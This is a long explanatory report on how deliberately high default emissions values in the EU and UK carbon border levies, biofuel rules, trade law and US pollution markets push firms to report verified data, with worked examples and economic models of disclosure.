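In a hypothetical country, making a tonne of steel releases 2.5 tonnes of CO2 on average. The default is 2.75 tonnes in 2026, 3.0 in 2027 and 3.25 from 2028. The certificate price is €80, and the example ignores the deduction for free allowances. The table shows the extra cost per tonne of steel if the importer uses the default instead of the plant's actual emissions, with a minus sign for a saving.

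| Plant's real emissions per tonne | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 tonnes | €60 | €80 | €100 |
| 2.5 tonnes | €20 | €40 | €60 |
| 3.0 tonnes | −€20 | €0 | €20 |
| 3.5 tonnes | −€60 | −€40 | −€20 |

The clean plant at 2.0 tonnes loses money under the default every year, and loses more each time the mark-up rises. The plant at 3.0 tonnes saves €20 a tonne in 2026, breaks even in 2027 and loses €20 a tonne in 2028. A plant gains from the default when its emissions exceed the country average by more than the mark-up. The plant at 3.5 tonnes is 40 percent above the average, so it still gains in 2028.

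With the 1 percent mark-up for fertilisers, the default in the same country would be 2.525 tonnes. The plant at 3.0 tonnes would save €38 on every tonne by using the default, so it would have no financial reason to report.

If reporting would save €20 a tonne, an importer still has little to gain on a small shipment once itaccounts for the cost of sending a verifier to the plant. For 2026 goods the data must cover the whole calendar year, so verification cannot start until 2027. To report, a plant must also know the emissions of its input materials, which the rules call precursors, and of the materials used to make them.

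The deduction for free allowances can change the result considerably. The European Union has separate benchmarks for actual emissions and for default values. For default values, the benchmark depends on the production route that officials assigned to the country, even if the mill uses a different process. Thailand's assigned route is scrap melted in electric furnaces, whose benchmark is only 0.072 tonnes, so Thai coil gets almost no deduction. This is why it costs almost as much as Chinese coil in the table above, although its default value is about 40 percent lower.

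Suppose a mill in the hypothetical country melts scrap and emits 0.5 tonnes per tonne of coil, while its country's assigned route is the blast furnace. Without the deduction, switching from the 2026 default to verified data would save (2.75 − 0.5) × €80, or €180 a tonne. With the deduction, the default charge is €113 a tonne. If the scrap benchmark of 0.072 applied to the mill's verified data, the mill's charge would be €34 and the saving would fall to €79.

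Producers that pay a carbon price at home have another reason to report. An importer that declares actual emissions can deduct the carbon price the producer paid, if there is evidence of it. An importer that uses default values can deduct only a default carbon price for the country, which the Commission may start publishing in 2027.

### Materials of unknown origin

Steel products often contain metal from several countries. A mill may roll coil from slabs (thick blocks of cast steel) bought in another country, and the importer must count the emissions from both making the slab and rolling it. If the mill verifies its own emissions but has no verified data for the slab, it may combine its verified figure for rolling with a default value for the slab.

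A middling default for slabs of unknown origin would give some mills a reason to be vague about where their slabs came from. McCloskey put the 2026 default for one type of slab at 1.771 tonnes of emissions per tonne for Brazil and 4.697 for India, both including the mark-up. If the default for unknown origin were 3.0, a mill using Indian slabs could save about €136 per tonne of slab, at €80 a certificate, by claiming not to know their origin. A mill using Brazilian slabs would still show its invoices to get the lower default, so the unknown group would consist mostly of high-emission steel.

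The EU closed this gap by assigning a precursor of unknown origin the default value of the country with the highest emissions for that product. According to the recital, the rule is meant to stop firms from claiming ignorance to escape a high default. Because no country's value is higher, a firm can never lower its charge by withholding the origin, and any firm whose supplier is in another country gains by proving where the precursor came from. An honest trader who has lost the paperwork is also charged the maximum.

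The rule has less effect on finished goods, because importers must declare the goods' country of origin at customs anyway. It may matter more in 2028, when the levy is due to extend to 417 more products containing a lot of steel or aluminium, under a provisional deal described in Silva (2026), *EU widens CBAM to 417 downstream goods, retains safeguard clause*. Longer supply chains make it easier for firms to lose track of a material, or to claim that they have.

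### The British levy

The UK's levy starts on 1 January 2027 and covers aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen, and iron and steel. Importers may use independently verified data or default values, according to the UK government's *Factsheet carbon border adjustment mechanism*. In 2027 and 2028 each steel product has one default, regardless of origin. The government calculated it as a trade-weighted average, in which countries that sell more to Britain count for more, and left out imports from the EU. It then added 10 percent, an increase it did not apply to fertilisers. SteelOrbis' *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values* (2026) lists the values and gives the government's principle that using a default should bring no advantage over determining the actual emissions.

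A single value cannot satisfy that principle for every producer. The British default for one type of hot-rolled coil is 3.468 tonnes. The EU's default for the same product from India is 4.708 tonnes, which is an average of 4.28 tonnes plus a mark-up. The British default would therefore understate a typical Indian mill's emissions by about 19 percent. Under the EU's rules, the same mill would pay on 4.708 tonnes and could lower its charge by reporting its actual emissions.

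Trade weighting also has odd effects. The British default for cold-rolled coil is 2.648 tonnes, lower than the default for hot-rolled coil, even though mills make cold-rolled coil by processing hot-rolled coil further. This is probably because Britain buys the two products from different mixes of countries.

The UK charges are smaller than the EU's. *UK unveils indicative CBAM calculation values for 2027* (Silva, 2026) calls the EU's defaults "highly punitive" and the British burden much lower. The main reason is how each system accounts for free allowances. The EU subtracts a fixed quantity of emissions and charges the full price for the rest, so every extra tonne of CO2 costs about €80. The UK lowers the price of every tonne. Its illustrative rate for steel is £9.69, compared with an average allowance price of £58.15.

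A plant that actually emits 2.0 tonnes per tonne of coil would pay about £34 a tonne on the British default and £19 on verified data, so reporting would save it roughly £14 a tonne. At the EU's price of €80, the same 1.468-tonne gap between the default and actual emissions would be worth €117 if the deductions were equal. The British saving will grow as the government withdraws free allowances, but in 2027 it may not cover the cost of verification on small orders.

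In May, before the government published its values, the US-based Climate Leadership Council's *UK CBAM Default Values Comments* (2026) argued that a global default, which ignores where goods are made, would overcharge efficient US producers and undercharge dirtier competitors. It also argued that such a default conflicted with the Finance Act 2026. An American producer can avoid the overcharge by reporting verified data. The undercharge is harder to fix, because a dirty producer may stay on the default.

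Another page by the council, *Global Default Values under the UK CBAM*, cites an estimate by the trade association UK Steel that the dirtiest Chinese steel could get an effective discount of 86 percent. The estimate predates the October values and must rest on other assumptions. With a default of 3.468 tonnes, hot-rolled coil would get that discount only if making it emitted about 25 tonnes per tonne of steel, nearly three times the EU's very high default for Indonesia.

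The government plans to introduce country-specific values in 2029 and to review the mark-up then. Those values would reflect differences between countries, but not between plants within a country. A briefing from CITP, a British research centre on trade policy, warns that national averages favour a country's less efficient producers. It also describes "emission shuffling", in which producers send their cleaner goods to strict markets and the rest elsewhere. Verified data can't prevent this, because the figures for the cleaner goods sent to Britain are accurate.

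### Electricity and biofuels

A high default encourages reporting only if producers can realistically prove a lower figure. Under the EU's border levy, electricity producers have largely lacked a way to do so. The default is the CO2 intensity of a country's fossil-fuelled power alone, even if much of its electricity comes from dams or wind farms. For a country that generates half its power from hydropower and half from coal at 0.9 tonnes of CO2 per megawatt-hour, the default charge at €80 a tonne would be €72 per megawatt-hour. A charge based on the average for its whole grid would be €36.

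To use actual emissions instead of default values, an importer must have a direct contract with the power producer, prove that the grid had room to carry the electricity to the EU, and match production to reserved cross-border capacity within the same hour. The power station must emit no more than 550 grams of fossil CO2 per kilowatt-hour, and an accredited verifier must receive reports at least monthly. The European Commission's *Proposal for a regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) acknowledges that the current rules are too rigid, may overestimate emissions and give foreign producers little incentive to reduce them.

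The EU's biofuel rules, which predate the border levy, apply a conservative margin more selectively. The Renewable Energy Directive of 2018 requires a biofuel to save a minimum share of emissions compared with fossil fuel. A producer may calculate its own emissions or use published values, which come in two versions. The "typical" value is a central estimate, while the "default" value adds 40 percent to emissions from processing but nothing to those from growing the crop or transporting it.

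For biodiesel made from rapeseed, the figures in grams of CO2 equivalent per megajoule of fuel are:

| Stage | Typical value | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| Growing the crop | 32.0 | 32.0 |
| Processing | 11.7 | 16.3 |
| Transport | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Total | 45.5 | 50.1 |
| Saving compared with fossil fuel, at 94.0 | 52 percent | 47 percent |

Plants that were already operating in early October 2015 have to reach a saving of 50 percent. Rapeseed biodiesel from such a plant would pass on typical values, but the directive requires the plant to use either the default value, on which the fuel fails, or its own data. The plant can keep the published figures for growing and transport and show only that its processing emissions are no higher than the remaining 13.2 grams, so even a plant somewhat worse than typical can pass.

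The surcharge falls on the stage that the fuel producer itself controls and can measure, so the producer can get the proof it needs mainly from its own energy bills. Farm emissions depend on fertiliser use and soil across many suppliers, and to avoid a surcharge there, the producer would need records it may be unable to get. Newer plants have to reach higher savings, up to 65 percent for transport biofuels, and rapeseed biodiesel falls short of these even on typical values. The surcharge makes no difference for these plants, because the producer would need better data or a cleaner process even without it.

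### How high may the figure go?

EU law limits the mark-up through the principle of proportionality, which requires a measure to suit its purpose and go no further than necessary. The border regulation also requires a "proportionately designed mark-up", set at a level that protects the environmental integrity of the levy. An importer challenging a default in court could question whether plants vary as much as the Commission assumed. Its case would be strongest where the default already uses the 90th percentile of reported emissions, because the mark-up would then account for dirtier-than-average plants a second time. The Commission must revise the default values and mark-ups by December 2027.

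World trade law raises a different issue, whether foreign producers can use their own data at all. The leading case, *US–Gasoline*, arose from a 1993 EPA rule that compared the quality of each refiner's gasoline with a 1990 baseline. American refiners could generally use their own baseline and reconstruct it from other evidence if their records were incomplete. Imported gasoline generally had to meet a statutory baseline based on the average quality of American gasoline in 1990. EPA argued that it could not reliably verify foreign refiners' data.

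Suppose two refiners, one American and one Venezuelan, both made gasoline in 1990 that scored 110 on a pollution index, where the statutory baseline was 100. The American refiner could go on selling gasoline at 110, while the Venezuelan one had to improve to 100 or sell elsewhere. A foreign refiner at 90 would have gained, because the rule let it make dirtier gasoline. A default based on a country average works in much the same way.

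Venezuela and Brazil complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO). In 1996 its Appellate Body accepted that the rule served to conserve clean air, but found that the United States had applied it in a way that discriminated unjustifiably and amounted to a disguised restriction on trade. The United States had not properly explored cooperating with the two governments to verify the data, and it had considered the statutory baseline's cost to domestic refiners but not its cost to foreign ones. In August 1997 EPA allowed foreign refiners to apply for their own baselines.

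The EU and UK levies avoid the clearest fault in the gasoline rule, because any foreign plant may submit its own verified data. The EU can also point out that its own plants face cautious estimates when their data are missing. But an EU operator with a good backup meter adds only a small margin, while a foreign plant with equally good but unverified records gets its country's average plus the full mark-up.

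A foreign producer could also argue that the right to report means little if it cannot find a verifier. The Commission expected a shortage of verifiers in 2026, and they can apply to join the CBAM registry only from September of that year. McCloskey quoted a consultant who warned that Chinese firms might break their country's security rules by giving foreign verifiers unrestricted access. *US–Gasoline* suggests that the EU would have a stronger defence if it could show it had tried to solve such problems with other governments.

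American anti-dumping law goes further and openly allows officials to use missing data against a firm. Dumping means exporting goods at less than their normal value, usually the price in the exporter's home market, and the US Department of Commerce sets a duty to cancel the difference. It sends exporters detailed questionnaires and checks the answers. Under section 776 of the Tariff Act of 1930, if a firm withholds information, misses a deadline or gives answers that officials cannot verify, the department fills the gap with "facts otherwise available". If the firm also failed to cooperate to the best of its ability, the department may choose from those facts ones that are adverse to the firm, a practice usually called "adverse facts available".

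In a hypothetical case, American producers allege in a petition that foreign steel is being dumped at a margin of 60 percent. Two exporters answer all of the Commerce Department's questions and receive duties of 8 and 12 percent. Exporters that the department did not examine individually receive an average of about 10 percent. Another exporter ignores the questionnaire. The department may assign it the petition's 60 percent if it has checked that figure against independent sources as far as practicable. If that exporter's real margin was also 10 percent, failing to respond adds $500,000 in duties on every $1 million of goods.

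In a case brought by the Italian pasta maker De Cecco, a US federal appeals court held in 2000 that such a rate should be a reasonably accurate estimate of the firm's real rate, with some built-in increase to deter non-cooperation. Since Congress changed the law in 2015, the department no longer has to estimate what the rate would have been if the firm had cooperated, or show that the rate reflects the firm's commercial reality.

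Under the WTO's Anti-Dumping Agreement, a firm that does not cooperate may end up worse off than one that does, but investigators should not disregard imperfect information from a firm that has acted to the best of its ability. The border levies do not make this distinction, so a small foundry that cannot afford a verifier pays on the same default value as a large mill that hides its emissions.

In the American system, however, effort does not excuse poor records. In a 2003 case involving Nippon Steel, the same appeals court held that a firm must make its maximum effort. The court allowed for honest mistakes but not for carelessness or inadequate record-keeping, so an exporter that never kept the data can face the same adverse rate as one that refuses to hand them over.

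## Why would a high default make a firm report?

A high default gives a firm a reason to report if it can prove that its real emissions are lower. The reasoning comes from economic research on sellers who know more about their goods than buyers do. Emissions rules differ from that setting because proof costs money and a regulator has to decide in advance what to assume about a firm that offers no proof.

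### Silence as bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with closed boxes of apples. Buyers can tell from a box's size that it holds between 0 and 100 apples, and they know the seller has counted them. The seller may say nothing but cannot lie, because anyone can open the box later and check.

If a seller doesn't say how many apples are in a box, buyers should assume that it is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said that there were at least three and got a better price. In the same way, if the seller says that there are at least six, buyers should assume that there are exactly six. A seller with 60 apples has to say so, because buyers will offer him the price of an empty box if he says nothing. Only a seller with an empty box gains nothing by speaking.

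Economists call this process unravelling. A seller with 100 apples in his box loses the most if buyers assume it is average, so he discloses his count first. The average among the undisclosed boxes then falls, which gives the seller with 99 apples more reason to disclose, and so on down to zero. With emissions, the cleanest firms report first, and the average emissions of the rest rise.

Grossman asked whether the law should force sellers to disclose. He found that even a monopolist who will never meet his customers again reveals everything, so a ban on lying would be enough. But he assumed that proof costs almost nothing, as with the weight of a diamond. His result does not cover a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, because nobody can check what "best" means. For cases where buyers cannot verify quality cheaply, he looked at warranties. A carmaker may be unable to prove how well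 it built a car, but it can promise to pay for breakdowns, and buyers would take anything less than a full warranty as a bad sign.

Paul Milgrom reached a similar result in a 1979 working paper, in which buyers expect any product information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. The published version, *Good News and Bad News*, appeared in 1981, the same year as Grossman's article.

### Penalty defaults

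Buyers can respond to silence by offering less, but an emissions authority needs a written rule that treats silence with suspicion. Contract law has similar rules. Courts traditionally fill gaps in contracts with the terms that most parties would have wanted. In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that lawmakers should sometimes choose a term that the better-informed party does not want, which they called a penalty default. That party then has a reason to write its own term into the contract, and doing so reveals what it knows.

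One of their examples is the 1854 English case *Hadley v Baxendale*. A carrier was late in delivering a mill's broken shaft to the engineers who were to make a new one, and the mill stood idle. The court refused to award the owners their lost profits because the carrier had no reason to expect such a loss. Under this rule, a customer with an unusual amount at stake has to say so beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more. Similarly, American courts will supply a missing price in a contract for goods but generally not a missing quantity, because the parties can easily write down a quantity, while a court would struggle to reconstruct it.

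A conservative emissions default is harder to escape than a default rule in a contract, because the firm needs measurements and a verifier rather than one more sentence in the contract. The emissions default also counts toward a total. Because the default is deliberately unfavourable, the total is wrong if the firm doesn't report its real figure.

### A tax with a choice

*Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023) applies the disclosure argument to pollution taxes. In adverse selection, the best members of a group tend to leave when everyone faces the same price, as when healthy people drop out of an insurance scheme. This usually damages a market, but here it helps the regulator.

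Each firm chooses between two taxes. If it pays to have its emissions verified, it pays tax on those emissions. If not, it pays a tax on its output, at a rate based on the average emissions of the firms that did not disclose. For a firm whose output is fixed, the choice comes down to this:

report if tax × (default − own emissions per unit) × output > cost of verification

In the full model a firm also adjusts its output to the tax, so it compares its profits under the two options. Cicala and colleagues assume many small competing firms with the same production costs but different emissions per unit. The government can see how much each firm produces, but not what it emits. It knows the distribution of emission rates across the industry or, in one version, only their average. Verification has a fixed cost, and a firm cannot fake the result.

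Five hypothetical producers each make one unit of a good and emit 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units of pollution, 15 in all. The tax is 1 per unit of pollution, and verification costs 0.6. The regulator first sets the default at the average, 3. Producer 1 reports because it would then pay 1.6, including verification, instead of 3. Producer 2 also reports, because it would pay 2.6. Producer 3 would pay 3.6, so it does not report. The regulator then subtracts the verified emissions from the known total and sets a new default for the remaining producers.

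| Round | Default | New reporters | Still silent | Average of the silent producers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 and 2 | 3, 4 and 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 4.5 | None | 4 and 5 | 4.5 |

The process stops at a default of 4.5, because producer 4 would pay 4.6 if it reported. If verification were free, producer 4 would leave too, and producer 5 would then face a default equal to its own emissions. Free verification therefore reveals every firm's emissions, just as in Grossman's example. Cicala and colleagues prove that this round-by-round procedure settles at a single stopping point if prices stay fixed and the gap between a firm's emissions and the average of all dirtier firms shrinks as firms get dirtier. Among the five producers, the gap shrinks from 2.5 for producer 1 to 1 for producer 4.

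### What a mark-up adds

A 30 percent mark-up raises the last default from 4.5 to 5.85, and both remaining producers report, since even producer 5 would pay only 5.6 by reporting. A smaller mark-up would also work if it exceeded 12 percent. Once producer 4 reports, the default is producer 5's own rate plus the mark-up, so the mark-up has to exceed producer 5's verification cost, which is 0.6 on a tax bill of 5. With a 10 percent mark-up, producer 4 would report but producer 5 would not.

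These figures depend on the regulator updating the average. If it keeps the default at 3, producers 3, 4 and 5 don't report, and the total counts 9 units for them, although they emit 12. The table compares this with other rules.

| Rule for the default | Final default | Silent producers | Emissions counted for them | Their real emissions | Total spent on verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all five, never updated | 3 | 3, 4 and 5 | 9 | 12 | 1.2 |
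| The same, plus 30 percent | 3.9 | 4 and 5 | 7.8 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Average of silent producers, updated | 4.5 | 4 and 5 | 9 | 9 | 1.8 |
| Highest rate in the industry | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2.4 |
| Average of silent producers, updated, plus 30 percent | 5.85 | None | – | – | 3.0 |

A fixed average would need a mark-up of about 87 percent to make producer 5 report. In a 2023 talk, Cicala and colleagues described the EU's border levy as consistent with their mechanism, but the levy starts from a country's average over all its plants. Unless the Commission excludes reporting plants when it revises those averages, the levy works more like the second row of the table than the last.

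### What the scheme gains

Taxing verified emissions has two benefits. Clean firms pay less and expand at the expense of dirty ones, and a firm that reports has a reason to cut its emissions, because its tax falls when it does. A silent firm pays the same default however much it cleans up. For the first benefit, Cicala and colleagues derive an approximate formula that holds when the tax is small compared with the price of the good:

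gain over a flat output tax ≈ (v − τ/2) × τ × s′ × Var(ε) − F × share of firms that report

Here v is the harm done by one unit of pollution, τ is the tax, s′ is how strongly output responds to price, and F is the cost of verifying one firm. Var(ε) is the variance, or spread, of the rates on which firms actually pay tax. The scheme gains more when firms differ more, because a flat tax then fits them less well.

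In the example, the producers pay tax on rates of 1, 2, 3, 4.5 and 4.5, which have a variance of 1.9. Their real rates have a variance of 2. By this formula, reports from three of the five producers achieve 95 percent of the gain available from perfect information, before subtracting the cost of verification. Getting the last two to report would cost another 1.2 and add only the remaining 5 percent.

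Firms may therefore report too much. When producer 3 reports in the second round, it saves 1 in tax and spends 0.6 on verification. Producers 4 and 5 each pay 0.5 more, so the government still collects 12 from the three of them. Unless producer 3 expands or cuts its emissions, spending the 0.6 only shifts tax from one firm to others. The best policy in the model is therefore to set the default at the plain average of the firms that don't report and charge a certification fee equal to the tax saving of the last firm that ought to report. A mark-up instead makes reporting more attractive than the model recommends.

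In the model, information matters only for its effects on production and pollution. A regulator that also wants records for inspections or for checking national totals has a reason to go further than the model implies. If inspectors are scarce, the scheme also lets them spend more time on unverified firms as verified ones drop off the list. That extra scrutiny gives the unverified firms a reason to come forward.

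### Methane from oil wells

Cicala and colleagues apply the model to methane leaks in the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, which produces about 30 percent of American oil. In a random sample of well sites, 15 percent of the sites accounted for 70 percent of emissions, while emissions were too low to detect in nearly a third of the measurements. An output tax would be easy to introduce, because producers already pay royalties on what they extract. The calculation covers about 3,000 sites drilled in 2019 and their expected emissions over eight years, with the harm from methane set at $1,500 a tonne.

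| Policy | Cut in methane, from 2.11 million tonnes | Net gain |
|---|---|---|
| Output tax at the average rate | 0.08 million tonnes (4 percent) | $0.06 billion |
| Tax on each site's emissions, approximate formula | 1.70 million tonnes (80 percent) | $1.27 billion |
| Tax on each site's emissions, exact solution of one version | 1.14 million tonnes (54 percent) | $1.20 billion |

The 54 percent figure is probably a better guide than the 80 percent figure in the paper's introduction, because the tax could exceed the value of the oil and gas at the dirtiest sites, where the approximate formula effectively implies cancelling more wells than exist. The net gains barely differ between the two estimates. All these figures are uncertain because the emissions data come from a small sample. The 95 percent range for the cut under the approximate formula runs from 0.76 to 3.74 million tonnes.

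In the simulation, about 65 percent of sites report in the first round, but this brings almost no benefit because these sites leak little and the default for the rest has not yet changed. After the first update of the default, another 20 percent of sites report, and gains rise by about $300 million. Cicala and colleagues expect the remaining sites to report after later updates, because the dirtiest sites have cheap ways to cut their leaks and can lower their tax by doing so only if they report.

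Here the last sites to report matter most because they emit most of the methane, whereas in the five-producer example they add little. The gain averages about $425,000 a site. Cicala and colleagues estimate that eight years of monthly inspections, with some equipment, would cost no more than $100,000. But if the default never changed, companies would pay to verify 65 percent of sites with almost no benefit.

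### Steel from Brazil

The results are less favourable when firms can sell elsewhere. Cicala and colleagues model a carbon tax that applies both within the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to steel imported from Brazil. Brazil has no such tax in the model. Its blast furnaces emit about 2.07 tonnes of CO2 per tonne of steel and its electric furnaces 0.46 tonnes. Verification costs only about $0.49 per tonne of steel.

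Compared with taxing only the OECD's own steelmakers, a flat tariff based on Brazil's average emissions adds $714 million a year to world welfare. Letting Brazilian mills choose to report instead reduces that gain by about $6 million. Clean mills report and export their steel, while the dirtiest mills expand to supply Brazil, where they aren't taxed. Cicala and colleagues call this effect backfilling. It costs $228 million and cancels the benefits of moving production to cleaner mills.

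The scheme does better if a certification fee limits how many mills report. With the best fee, backfilling costs only $10 million and the total gain rises to $866 million, about 71 percent of what a carbon tax in both regions would achieve. Emissions fall by 11.1 million tonnes, twice as much as under the flat tariff. In this case, a default that led every clean producer to report would do harm.

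In her conference discussion *Comments on : Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (2023), the economist Fanny Henriet questioned the assumption that clean and dirty mills have the same production costs. She described an extreme case in which clean mills respond strongly to prices and dirty mills do not. In this case, foreign buyers are sensitive to price, domestic buyers are not, and no mill can cut its emissions. A border tax based on each mill's emissions would then raise world emissions above their level with no tax, while an output tax would not. She also doubted whether a certification fee would comply with world trade rules.

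The steel results may also have changed since 2023. In the abstract of the latest version, Cicala, Hemous and Olsen (2026) still report significant gains for methane but mention international policy only as an extension of the analysis.

### Conditions for the incentive to work

Proof has to be hard to fake. Suppose a lax certifier would confirm any figure for a fee of 0.6. All five producers would then claim emissions of 1, and the regulator would count 5 units instead of 15. It would do better to apply the average of 3 to everyone and accept no reports. The campaign group Earthworks claims that something like this happens with American gas that companies sell as low in methane. According to its *Certified Gaslighting*, the industry's continuous monitors at well sites regularly miss pollution events.

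The firm's costs also have to rise with the default. If the tax were 0.2 instead of 1, producer 1 would save only 0.4 by reporting, which is less than verification costs, so nobody would report. Where a government collects data without charging for emissions, a high default costs the firm nothing directly.

A charge that applies only above a threshold gives a narrower incentive to report. Suppose that each producer pays a fixed charge of 1 if its figure is above 3.5 and nothing otherwise. With a default of 3, none of the five reports, and producers 4 and 5 avoid the charge. With a default of 4.5, the first three each pay 0.6 for verification to avoid the charge, but producers 4 and 5 have no reason to report because they would owe it anyway. Raising the default further, to 5.85, changes nothing because the default only has to be above the threshold.

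Verification has to cost less than it saves. If it cost 1.2 instead of 0.6, producers 1 and 2 would still report, but producer 3 would not, and the default would settle at 4. If it cost more than 2, nobody would report even in the first round. Because the saving grows with output and much of the cost of verification does not, a small, clean firm may not report while a large firm that is only slightly cleaner than average does.

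The regulator also needs to know each producer's output, because a default is a rate. If producer 5 could hide half its output, it would pay 2.25 instead of 4.5 and have even less reason to report. Output is easier to check at a border, where customs officers can weigh imported steel.

The regulator also needs a reliable estimate of total emissions to update the default. It got 4 in the second round by subtracting the verified emissions from 15 and dividing the rest by three. If it had underestimated the total at 13, the default would have settled at 3.33, and the regulator would have counted 10 units for three silent producers that emit 12. The total should not come only from the firms' reports. Cicala and colleagues note that remote measurements of methane leaks in the Permian are 3 to 15 times the amount that companies record in the federal reporting programme.

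### The case for an accurate default

A deliberately high default can make the total inaccurate, and it is hardest on firms that have nothing to hide but cannot measure their emissions. Suppose producer 2 has old equipment and cannot get its emissions verified at a reasonable cost, while producers 1, 3 and 4 report. If the default is 5, the highest rate in the industry, producer 2 pays two and a half times what it should, and the regulator counts 18 units instead of 15.

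An updated average charges producer 2 less, but it also weakens the incentive for the others to report. After producer 1 has reported, the average for producers 2 to 5 is 3.5. Producer 3 would pay 3.6 if it reported, so reporting stops there. The total is correct, but producer 2 pays 3.5 instead of 2, while producers 4 and 5 pay less than their emissions warrant. Failure to report is no longer good evidence of high emissions, because some firms are unable to report.

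The main reply is that an industry average becomes inaccurate once firms can choose whether to use it. The firms that rely on it are mostly the dirtier ones, so a default set at the average undercounts their emissions. If the regulator cannot recalculate the average each year, a mark-up is a rough substitute. This is close to the Commission's stated reason for its mark-ups. The argument justifies an increase large enough to match the emissions of the firms that do not report. A larger increase needs another justification, such as the value of having the records.

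Partial proof can help firms that cannot measure exactly. Grossman's seller did not have to give an exact number, and buyers treated a label of "at least six" as six. If producer 2 could show from its fuel bills that it emits no more than 3, the regulator could charge it on 3 instead of 5. It would still be charged for 1 unit too many instead of 3, and the total would be 16, much closer to the true 15. The American rule for power plants with scrubbers works the same way.

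## Do high defaults lead to more complete reporting?

Firms that face high substitute values usually report nearly complete data, but it is hard to show that the substitute values are the reason. Governments tend to introduce measurement requirements, emissions prices and missing-data rules together. In the years that follow, firms also buy better instruments and their staff learn to use them. Any of these changes could explain why little data is missing.

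A good test would compare similar firms under different defaults, or follow the same firms before and after a default changed. American air pollution markets have long records but offer no obvious comparison of this kind. In 2015 Germany changed how much a supplier gained from a low emissions figure for its biofuel. The EU will raise the mark-ups in its border levy in steps, which could allow a better test, but importers have not yet filed any declarations.

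### American power plants

Power plants began collecting data for the Acid Rain Program in January 1995, under the scale that gives higher substitute values to plants with worse monitoring records. An EPA conference paper, *Lessons learned about monitor performance from Acid Rain Program emissions data* (1997), found substitute data in fewer than 3 percent of 5.32 million hourly records from the second quarter of 1996. A *Monitoring Insights* study of nearly 4,000 combustion units (EPA, 2021) put the share at 0.6 percent for 2015 to 2019.

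| | Second quarter of 1996 | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly records filled with substitute data | Under 3 percent | 0.6 percent (2015–2019) |
| Availability of the median monitor | 98 percent | 99.6 to 99.9 percent for the four main measurements (end of 2020) |
| Equivalent hours lost per year at a plant that never stops | About 175 | About 9 to 35 |

The counts cover slightly different sets of instruments, but this probably matters little because the improvement is so large. About three quarters or more of the monitors for CO2, SO2 and the rate of nitrogen oxides were above 99 percent. EPA reports that all flow monitors were above 99 percent, but its charts leave out a few outliers, so the true share is probably slightly lower.

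The scale gives operators a clear reason to stay above 95 percent but a weaker one to reach 99.8 percent. An operator at 96 percent and an operator at 99.8 percent fill a short gap in the same way, but the extra availability helps if a monitor breaks down for longer. At a plant that never stops, a two-week breakdown lowers availability by 3.8 percentage points. The operator at 96 percent would fall to about 92 percent and face higher substitute values, while the operator at 99.8 percent would fall only to 96. Operators also have reasons unrelated to the scale to maintain their monitors, since the rules require regular quality tests and a monitor that fails one stops producing valid data.

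EPA's explanation in both studies is that plants want to avoid overreporting because their emissions count towards their trading obligations. This is plausible, but every plant in the programme faced the same scale, so the figures cannot show how many gaps there would have been under a milder rule. Many coal plants also closed between 1996 and 2020, and if the older ones had worse monitors, the median would have risen even if maintenance had not improved.

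A few monitors probably account for most of the remaining gaps. The median flow monitor was missing only 0.1 percent of its data at the end of 2020, but operators used substitute data for 1.1 percent of flow hours between 2015 and 2019. Although the periods differ, an average so far above the median suggests that some plants lose data for weeks while most lose almost none. At the plants with long gaps, either the high substitute values were too weak a deterrent or the breakdowns were hard to prevent.

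EPA also sorted the 1.1 million substituted hours by how likely the substitute was to overstate emissions, rating 35 percent low, 22 percent moderate and 42 percent high. Data gaps therefore often penalized operators by overstating their emissions. The high category was the largest for flow but the smallest for CO2 and SO2 concentrations.

The cautious values hardly affect the national total, because the hours in the high category were only 0.26 percent of the 181 million hours in the study. If operators had reported three times their real emissions in all those hours, the total would have been about 0.5 percent too high. A harsh default does little damage to the statistics when few plants use it, but many plants used one in the early years of a market in Southern California.

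### Southern California's market

The Regional Clean Air Incentives Market (RECLAIM) began in 1994. It set limits on nitrogen oxides (NOx) and sulphur oxides (SOx) from large industrial plants around Los Angeles and let the plants trade credits. A March 2005 audit by the regulator, the South Coast Air Quality Management District (AQMD), gives the share of reported emissions that plants calculated from missing-data rules. The rules did not apply in the programme's first year. The number of plants that used the rules is in brackets.

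| Year | NOx | SOx |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 23 percent (65) | 40 percent (12) |
| 1996 | 20 percent (61) | 16 percent (11) |
| 1997 | 18 percent (83) | 16 percent (17) |
| 1998 | 7.3 percent (77) | 13 percent (15) |
| 1999 | 9.6 percent (84) | 20 percent (13) |
| 2000 | 6.5 percent (82) | 10.7 percent (13) |
| 2001 | 8.1 percent (47) | 11 percent (9) |
| 2002 | 3.4 percent (85) | 4.8 percent (14) |
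| 2003 | 4.5 percent (87) | 4.7 percent (15) |

The decline is weaker evidence that operators responded to the rules than it first appears, because the default itself inflated the early figures. Most plants that used the missing-data rules in 1995 did so because the district had not certified their monitors in time. They had no earlier readings, so they had to assume that their equipment had run continuously at its maximum rated capacity, which may have produced figures far above their actual emissions.

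Suppose ten identical boilers each emit 100 tonnes a year, and one has no certified monitor. That boiler runs at 40 percent of capacity, but its operator must report what it would emit at full capacity, which is 250 tonnes. Together the ten operators report 1,150 tonnes, of which 22 percent is substitute data, although only a tenth of the real emissions went unmeasured. The next year the tenth boiler has a certified monitor that fails a tenth of the time, and its operator fills the gaps with accurate averages. The share of substitute data falls to 1 percent, but one operator is still using the missing-data rules.

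The table shows roughly this pattern. More plants used the rules for NOx in 2003 than in 1995, but they used them for shorter gaps and had past readings to fill them with. The amount of missing data almost certainly fell, though by less than the drop from 23 to 4.5 percent suggests. AQMD also warns against reading the 4.5 percent as the amount of overstatement, because some or all of those emissions were real and the district could not easily separate the real part from the margin.

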